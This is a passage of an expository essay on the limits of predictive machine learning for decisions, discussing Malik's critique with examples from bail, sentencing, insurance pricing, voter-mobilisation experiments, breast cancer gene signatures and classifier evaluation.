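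Kleinberg and colleagues list further examples, and Malik disputes three. The first is predicting which teacher will add the most value. Malik regards this as a causal question about what makes teachers effective. He adds that the underlying study measured value by standardised test scores, which are an unreliable proxy for learning. His second objection is stronger, because a school can sensibly hire the candidate predicted to teach best without knowing why that person teaches well, but it may hire the wrong one if the scores are a poor measure of learning.

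Malik objects to using online reviews to target restaurant inspections because owners may change how carefully they follow the rules once they know how inspectors choose. That would break the condition that the action doesn't affect the outcome, as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Owners can also manipulate reviews. Kleinberg and colleagues are aware that people respond to enforcement, and suggest it as a subject for research. The third example is creditworthiness, which Malik calls a construct whose usual proxies have long caused oppression and increased inequality. Lenders can at least check whether a borrower repaid, but repayment depends heavily on circumstances outside the borrower's control, and may also depend on the lender's interest rate.

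Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) think true umbrella problems are rare. For *Against Predictive Optimization*, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages about decision-making algorithms, and closely studied eight systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found no problem in which one could identify the best intervention without causal modelling. They chose the eight systems for their consequences, so this finding doesn't estimate how common umbrella problems are. "Best" is also a demanding standard, because a forecast can improve on what officials do now without leading to the ideal action. Still, the finding puts the burden of proof on the people who deploy these systems, as Wang and colleagues want.

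### Knowing who will fail, and knowing how to help

The umbrella example is easy partly because everyone already knows that umbrellas keep people dry. A college that wants fewer students to drop out may have several ways to help, and a forecast of who will leave does not identify the right one. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2024), by Liu, Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and a colleague, shows when such a forecast is the best thing to measure. Kleinberg was also the first author of the umbrella paper.

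In a simple version of their model, a student returns for a second year only if they aren't overworked at a job and have grasped calculus. A quarter of students are overworked and, independently, a quarter haven't grasped calculus. Out of 16 students, then, 9 return, 3 leave only because of work, 3 leave only because of calculus, and 1 leaves with both problems. Financial aid fixes overwork and tutoring fixes the trouble with calculus, but the college can give each student only one of them.

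Suppose the college can perfectly forecast which 7 students will leave, but doesn't know why. If it tutors all 7, it keeps 3 of them. If it gives all 7 financial aid, it also keeps 3. A calculus test is a worse predictor, because it would miss the 3 students who leave only because of work. But it picks out 4 students for tutoring, and 3 of them stay, so the college keeps as many students by tutoring 4 as by tutoring all 7.

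Liu and colleagues prove a general result for models like this one, where every variable is yes or no. If no single action would rescue everyone who is going to fail, some other measurement is more useful than a perfect forecast of the outcome, as long as acting costs less than a success is worth. If one action would rescue everyone, no measurement is more useful than the forecast. The proof assumes that the planner knows how causes lead to outcomes and could measure any combination of those causes, which colleges can't do. In practice a college may have only a forecast, which can still draw attention to students nobody had noticed.

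### Bail in New York, sentencing in Virginia

Bail looks closer to an umbrella problem. A judge decides whether to release an arrested person before trial, and the decision is supposed to depend on what that person would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm, using records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Strict judges jailed more people than lenient ones, but the extra people came from the whole range of risk. Strict judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime with half as many extra people in jail if they had followed the predicted risk. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and so did the percentage of Black and Hispanic people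 in jail.

These gains are simulated. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, and judges see things in court that the records leave out. The team used econometric methods to deal with both problems. It also assumed that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations.

Judges in Virginia received risk scores to help them sentence people for felonies, but were free to ignore them. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentencing but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Malik, citing their 2019 draft, adds that judges followed the recommendations a little less than half the time, and that longer sentences for high-risk defendants and shorter ones for low-risk defendants cancelled out. According to the draft's abstract, judges also appeared to use the scores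 less over time.

The judges' discretion explains part of the result. They departed from the scores in a consistent way, by being lenient to young defendants. Youth was the strongest correlate of reoffending, so following the scores more closely would have sent more young people to prison, and for longer. Many people think that immaturity makes an offender less culpable, but a model that predicts reoffending does not take culpability into account. The judges were also selective in their leniency. Among the judges who used the scores most, Black defendants became more likely to go to prison and their sentences were 17% longer, although race was not an input to the scores.

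The two studies are compatible. The New York simulation suggests that an algorithm ranks defendants by risk better than judges do, and the Virginia study shows that a ranking may achieve little when judges have other aims and can use it as they like. The studies also concern different decisions. Jail before trial prevents crime mainly by confining the person for a while, but a prison sentence may change how someone behaves after release, so a judge choosing a sentence needs to know its effect as well as the person's risk.

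### A modest defence from public health

Grote and Buchholz, in *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, accept that predictions are not interventions but think it premature to give up on purely predictive models. Causal methods rely on assumptions that are hard to test in a messy environment, and randomised trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, so waiting for causal knowledge also has drawbacks.

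Their main example is a study by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, both co-authors of the umbrella paper, of how doctors test for heart attacks. Using data from 250,000 emergency visits to one hospital, the two trained a model to predict the test result from what doctors could have known beforehand. They found that doctors tested many low-risk patients and failed to test many high-risk ones. They confirmed this by checking which patients had serious heart trouble within 30 days, and found the same pattern in national Medicare data. A common remedy for wasteful testing is to give doctors an incentive to test less, but the study suggests that this would also reduce testing of high-risk patients, and so harm them.

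Here a predictive model gave policymakers a good reason to reject a plausible policy. It helped less in finding a better one, other than giving doctors the model itself, so Grote and Buchholz call it "a mixed bag". They would use such models only where data is plentiful, the target is narrow and conditions are stable. Intensive care often meets these requirements, because the monitors change little and doctors know what to do when an alarm sounds. Much of social life does not, and when 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of children and families in one large study would turn out, their accuracy was low.

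### The price of life insurance

Malik's moral objection applies even to an accurate forecast in stable conditions. He draws on the historian Dan Bouk's account of a dispute in Massachusetts. In the 1880s and 1890s, life insurers charged African Americans more than white customers, often without their knowledge. Julius C. Chappelle, a Black state representative who worked as a janitor, proposed a bill to ban the practice.

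Frederick Homer Williams, a lawyer, chaired the committee that opposed the bill. He cited figures from the 1870 census, which put the death rate at 17.28 for "colored people" and 14.74 for whites, a difference of about 17%. He argued that the higher price was therefore "a matter of business" and that interference would probably end insurance for Black people. Chappelle's allies replied that Williams had answered the wrong question. The national figures from 1870 described many people who had only recently left slavery. The legislators were deciding about African Americans in Massachusetts and what their future could be, and neither side had statistics for that group. The bill passed, and other states followed.

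Part of this reply concerns the choice of group, as with the girls in Salta, because figures for Massachusetts might have looked quite different. But Malik thinks the ban would have been right even if the figures had been correct for the state. Poverty and discrimination shorten people's lives, and an insurer that charges them more because of that makes them even poorer.

The insurers' case is stronger than Williams suggested. Suppose 100 customers each have a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss this year, and another 100 have a 3% chance. Prices based on risk would be $100 and $300, before expenses. At a single price of $200, the first group pays twice its expected claims, and some of them will leave. If half do, the average expected claim among all remaining customers rises to $233. The insurer then has to raise the price, which drives out more low-risk customers. Economists call this adverse selection.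 A law that binds every insurer stops rivals from offering low-risk customers a lower price, but those customers can still go without insurance unless the state makes it compulsory.

When civil rights and feminist campaigners accused insurers of discrimination in the 1970s and 1980s, insurers also made a moral argument. They promoted the idea of "actuarial fairness", that each person should pay for their own risk. The historian Caley Horan, whom Malik cites, argues that this badly weakened attempts at regulation, because once campaigners had conceded that insurance had its own kind of fairness, applying ordinary social legislation to the industry became nearly impossible.

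Malik replies that "own risk" hides an inference from the group to the person. US car insurers, for example, base prices more on postal code than on driving record, because postal code may predict their costs better. A careful driver in a poor neighbourhood then pays for other people's accidents and thefts, and can do little about it except move. Malik draws on the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's point that a trait's relevance cannot justify using it, since "relevant" may mean only "correlated". He also proposes that classifications are wrong, however accurate, when they damage people's ability "to exist, survive, thrive, and change". That is too broad, because it would also condemn charging more to someone with a string of drink-driving convictions. The objection to postal codes needs only the narrower idea that people should not pay extra for circumstances they did not choose.

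Malik suggests that for some applications, the fair approach may be to share risk collectively or to direct resources to those at the highest risk. Better prediction makes that choice harder to avoid. Insurance works because people who can't tell who will suffer a loss agree to share its cost, and more accurate predictions let insurers divide them into smaller groups with different prices. If a model could predict each loss perfectly, actuarial fairness would require someone who was going to lose $10,000 to pay a $10,000 premium.

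## What Malik would add to prediction

Malik criticises machine learning used on its own. He thinks many of its problems go away when researchers combine it with other methods, so he considers its limits more a cultural problem among its users than a defect of the technique.

Malik sees uses for statistics, experiments and machine learning, but he thinks qualitative research is better than any quantitative method for identifying constructs and learning what events mean to the people involved. He borrows an example from the qualitative researcher Michael Quinn Patton, whose granddaughter's hospital record included her weight and the length of the labour but not why her parents had chosen her name. In machine learning, this matters most directly for labels, so Malik wants qualitative researchers to help design them and frame the whole project. He also suggests letting the people the data describe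 veto the labels and the model's purpose.

Malik's recorded demonstration is part of a talk for the Institute in Critical Quantitative, Computational, and Mixed Methodologies. In the talk, he gives social scientists practical guidance on when machine learning can replace statistical modelling and how to set it up. By the standards of his 2020 paper, a sociologist who has labelled 2,000 news articles by hand and wants labels for another 100,000 has a good use for machine learning. The sociologist would need another method to find out why the coverage changed.

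Malik calls mixed methods the most promising way forward, but he admits that little work exists on how to use them systematically with machine learning. Each method can take a lifetime to master, and reading one book is not enough to become an ethnographer.

### Phone calls to voters

Malik also has doubts about another remedy, modeling causes directly. If Y¹ is a person's outcome with a treatment and Y⁰ is the outcome without it, the effect on that person is Y¹ − Y⁰, but nobody can observe both outcomes. Researchers can check a forecast against held-back data, but they can't check a causal estimate this way because no dataset contains anyone's true effect. They have to compare different people and assume that they are comparable.

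Arceneaux, Gerber and Green (2005), in *Comparing Experimental and Matching Methods Using a Large-Scale Voter Mobilization Experiment*, tested how badly this can go wrong. Before the 2002 midterm elections, they randomly chose 60,000 households in Iowa and Michigan to receive a short non-partisan call urging one person in each to vote, while more than 1.8 million others got no call. Two phone banks reached 41.8% of the people on the list. The researchers later checked public records to see who had voted.

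They first compared everyone on the list with everyone off it, whether or not the person had answered. Chance alone had decided who was on the list, so the comparison was fair. The calls could affect only the people they reached, so the effect on those people was

(turnout on the list − turnout off the list) / 0.418

This came to 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.3. The researchers then ignored the random assignment and analysed the data as if they had only observed who took a call. They matched people who had taken a call with people who had not, using age, sex, district, household size and voting record in the previous two elections. They found exact matches for 90.7% of those reached.

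| Method | Estimated effect, listed numbers only | Including unlisted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Comparing people reached with people not reached | 6.2 | 10.7 |
| Regression on the recorded variables | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Exact matching | 2.8 | 4.4 |

Based on the matching estimate, an extra vote would cost a campaign $18, compared with $125 based on the experiment. The likely reason is that people who answer the phone and listen to a stranger are more inclined to vote than others with identical records. Matching also made one phone bank look over three times as effective as the other (4.7 points compared with 1.4), although the experiment found no significant difference between them. The phone bank that looked better had made fewer attempts to get through, so the people it reached were probably more unusual.

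Malik cites a later paper by the same three political scientists, *A Cautionary Note on the Use of Matching to Estimate Causal Effects* (2010), in which they had enough data to match each person called with 40 others. Matching again greatly exaggerated the effect. It also implied that a call about seat belts had produced a huge increase in turnout. More data did not help, because the error came from a variable nobody had recorded. Arceneaux and colleagues warn that researchers rarely know whether they have recorded enough variables for matching to work, though they do not think it always fails.

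Experiments avoid this problem but have others. Participants may not resemble the population or may not stick to their assigned treatment, and a process that occurs under controlled conditions may not occur outside them. An average effect is also a central tendency, so a programme that raises half the participants' scores by ten points and lowers the other half's by ten has an average effect of zero.

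### Race in a causal diagram

In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and analysts use it to decide what to hold constant. Malik doubts that race can be one of its variables. He draws on Issa Kohler-Hausmann's criticism of a common test for discrimination, in which an analyst asks whether someone would have been treated differently if only their race had been different. Kohler-Hausmann considers the comparison incoherent because race has affected so much of a person's life, such as where they grew up and how much their family owns. If the analyst changes all those things as well, there is no pure effect of race left to estimate.

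Malik notes that Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu extend the argument to sex. A related practical difficulty arises in Breiman's salary study, where the weight on gender compares men and women who have published the same number of papers. If the university had given women more teaching, and so less time to publish, the regression would count some of the discrimination as a legitimate reason for lower pay.

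One workaround is to study the perception of race, for example by sending employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Malik calls this clever but says it leaves out differences in life trajectories. That is a good objection to presenting the result as the whole effect of race. The experiment is still useful because it can show that employers respond to the name.

### The gene-signature trial

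Malik's best candidate for a prediction policy problem, where a forecast is enough to make a decision, is whether to give chemotherapy to a patient with early breast cancer. In 2002 researchers used data from 98 patients to search about 5,000 genes for those whose activity best predicted the course of the disease. The resulting 70-gene signature, MammaPrint, estimates the risk that the cancer will return elsewhere in the body.

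The gene signature predicted survival well. According to *A breast cancer gene signature for indolent disease*, 92% of the patients it rated low-risk were alive after ten years, compared with 59.5% of those it rated high-risk. These patients, who had no cancer in their lymph nodes, had received no drug treatment after surgery, so the figures could not show how much chemotherapy would have helped either group.

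Fatima Cardoso and colleagues published MINDACT, a trial of this question, in 2016. It included 6,693 patients at 112 institutions in nine European countries. Each patient had a clinical rating, based on features such as tumour size, and a genomic rating from the signature. The ratings disagreed for 2,142 patients, who were randomly assigned to have chemotherapy or not.

| Clinical risk | Genomic risk | Treatment |
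|---|---|---|
| High | High | Chemotherapy |
| Low | Low | No chemotherapy |
| High | Low | Decided at random |
| Low | High | Decided at random |

Among patients with high clinical but low genomic risk who did not receive chemotherapy, 94.7% were alive and free of distant metastasis after five years. The trial was designed to show a rate of at least 92%. The rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher with chemotherapy, but *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* notes that the trial was too small to settle that comparison. It weighs the possible benefit against a risk of about 0.5% each for severe heart failure and acute leukaemia. The investigators concluded that about 46% of women at high clinical risk might not need chemotherapy.

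Malik writes that chemotherapy "actually led to worse outcomes" for patients with low clinical but high genomic risk. *Beyond Chemotherapies*, a review of breast cancer treatment, reports only that chemotherapy did not improve their survival without metastasis. Malik's practical conclusion still holds. Doctors who relied on the genomic signature alone would have given these women a painful treatment with no demonstrated benefit, so he recommends using the signature as a second check on patients whose clinical risk is rated high.

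The signature was more useful for ruling treatment out because it forecast the risk without treatment, which limits how much treatment can help. If 94.7% of patients stay free of metastasis for five years without chemotherapy, chemotherapy could have prevented metastasis in at most 5.3% over that time. A high-risk forecast is much less useful to the doctor, because a dangerous tumour may not respond to the drugs. Chemotherapy is also meant to change the outcome being forecast, whereas an umbrella has no effect on the rain, so even Malik's best candidate is only partly a prediction policy problem.

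Longer follow-up made the result less reassuring for younger women. In 2021 the investigators reported that the gap in favour of chemotherapy had grown to 2.6 points after eight years. Among women with the most common type of breast cancer, which responds to hormones, the gap was about 5 points for those aged 50 or under and close to zero for older women. Anyone deciding from the average alone would have missed this difference. The results also can't show which of the women rated high-risk on both measures needed chemotherapy, because they all had it.

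### Hospitals the model has not seen

The signature took over a decade to go from development to trial results, and many models will never have a trial. Malik therefore also wants developers to be more careful about how they hold back data for testing. Cross-validation gives a fair estimate of accuracy only if the test cases are independent of the training cases. He cites research on recognising people's activities from sensor readings, in which accuracy fell from over 95% to about 78% when the researchers held out all the readings from certain people instead of a random selection of readings. Under the random split, the model had been trained on other readings from the same people.

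Malik also simulated the problem by fitting a regression with 21 weights to 100 training cases and testing it on another 100. The noise had a variance of 1, and the outcomes of any two cases had a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the cases are patients at one hospital, where faulty equipment shifts every reading by the same unknown amount. The shift accounts for half the variance, and differences between patients account for the rest. Estimating 21 weights from 100 cases adds 0.5 × 21/100 = 0.105 to the test error.

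On held-back patients from that hospital, the expected squared error is 0.5 + 0.105 = 0.605, because the model has learned that hospital's shift. At a second hospital, the model's predictions still include the first hospital's shift and don't account for the second's. Each shift adds 0.5, so the expected error is 1.605. The averages in Malik's simulation were 0.607 and 1.606. No split of the first hospital's data would have revealed the difference, but a developer with data from several hospitals could hold out one hospital at a time. Malik would prefer to call a model's results "backtesting" or "retrodiction" until someone has tested it in real use.

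### A third culture

Some researchers think the division between Breiman's two cultures is disappearing. Daoud and Dubhashi (2021), in *Melting together prediction and inference*, describe a "hybrid modeling culture" that uses predictive algorithms to estimate causal effects by filling in the outcomes that nobody could observe.

In one method, the T-learner, the analyst trains one algorithm on treated people and another on untreated people. Each algorithm then predicts what would have happened to people in the other group had they been in its own. In the simplest version, it uses the outcome of the person in its own group who has the same input. Daoud and Dubhashi illustrate the missing outcomes with four invented people.

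| Person | Treated | Input | Observed outcome | Predicted outcome in the other condition | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | Yes | 10 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| John | Yes | 11 | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Joe | No | 10 | 25 | 20 | −5 |
| Jan | No | 11 | 22 | 30 | 8 |

The average effect is 1.5, but the treatment appears to harm people with an input of 10 and help those with an input of 11. With real data, the algorithms might be random forests, which Breiman invented, and might use hundreds of inputs.

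The method assumes that, among people with the same inputs, treatment is as good as random. Matching needed the same assumption in the voter study, and a more flexible algorithm would not have made it true. When Arceneaux and colleagues added hundreds of interactions between variables to their regression, the estimate only rose from 2.7 to 2.8. Machine learning removes the need to guess the shape of the relationship. Although Daoud and Dubhashi say that the distinction between β̂ and ŷ has "melted away", the analyst still needs a reason to believe that no important confounder is missing.

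In *Machine Demons*, the sociologist Pardo-Guerra (2026) sees less of a change and argues that enthusiasts confuse two old ambitions. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being that could calculate the future from the position of every particle and the forces acting on it. Auguste Comte wanted a "social physics" that described regularities without searching for underlying causes. Pardo-Guerra argues that machine learning produces the kind of regularities Comte wanted, which people then describe as if they were Laplace's forces. Most social scientists who use machine learning still work within the causal frameworks they already had, so Pardo-Guerra takes the merger as a sign of continuity.

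The essay gives three reasons to doubt that machine learning will transform social science:

- People respond to being classified, and categories such as race differ between countries and change over time.
- Data depend on the circumstances in which people produced and labelled them, and a billion social media posts are no clearer about this than a thousand.
- Knowledge is something a community establishes together, and a machine that processes information does not have it.

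The first two are good reasons to doubt that a model of society could hold everywhere and for long, but they matter less for a forecast about one country next year. The third concerns who gives a result its meaning, and a forecast can be accurate without settling that. Pardo-Guerra accepts machine learning as a valuable instrument, but thinks a real break would need new concepts that come out of the analysis, communities able to validate them, and mechanisms that explain the patterns.

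### From predictions to outcomes

A forecast that officials act on can change what happens. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that developers, from the design stage onward, treat a predictive system as a change of policy and judge it by its effects on decisions and outcomes. Suppose tutoring would reduce one student's chance of dropping out from 60% to 58% and another's from 30% to 10%. A school that assigned its tutor by risk rather than by the effect of tutoring would choose the first student, who would benefit less.

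To evaluate a system, an organisation would compare it with the alternative, such as following fixed rules or leaving the decision to staff. Liu and colleagues' examples show why accuracy isn't enough. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-guided advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout suggested little or no effect. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored recommendations of programmes for jobseekers, which were based on estimated effects. That system predicted the right kind of quantity but changed little, so Liu and colleagues also want researchers to study how staff use predictions. They add that an agency may do more good by expanding a service than by predicting who should get it.

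This approach doesn't remove the difficulties Malik sees in causal methods. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced risk assessments, but Liu and colleagues point out that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms. Without a randomized trial, the evaluation needs assumptions like those that failed in the voter study.

Malik's recent work is on a narrower part of the problem, how to measure a classifier's performance in medicine. The programme of SDSS 2026, a statistics and data science conference, lists a short talk by him on 29 April about evaluating classifiers with biostatistical methods from diagnostic testing. These methods separately measure what share of sick people a test detects (its sensitivity) and what share of healthy people it clears (its specificity). Overall accuracy can obscure both. If 1% of patients have a disease,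 a classifier that clears everybody is 99% accurate but detects none of the sick patients.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each. Among 1,000 patients referred by specialists, 100 of whom are sick, it flags 90 sick people and 90 healthy ones, so half of its alarms are correct. If a hospital then uses it to screen 1,000 people, 10 of whom are sick, it flags 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones, so about 8% of its alarms are correct. Doctors would find the model much less useful, although its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.
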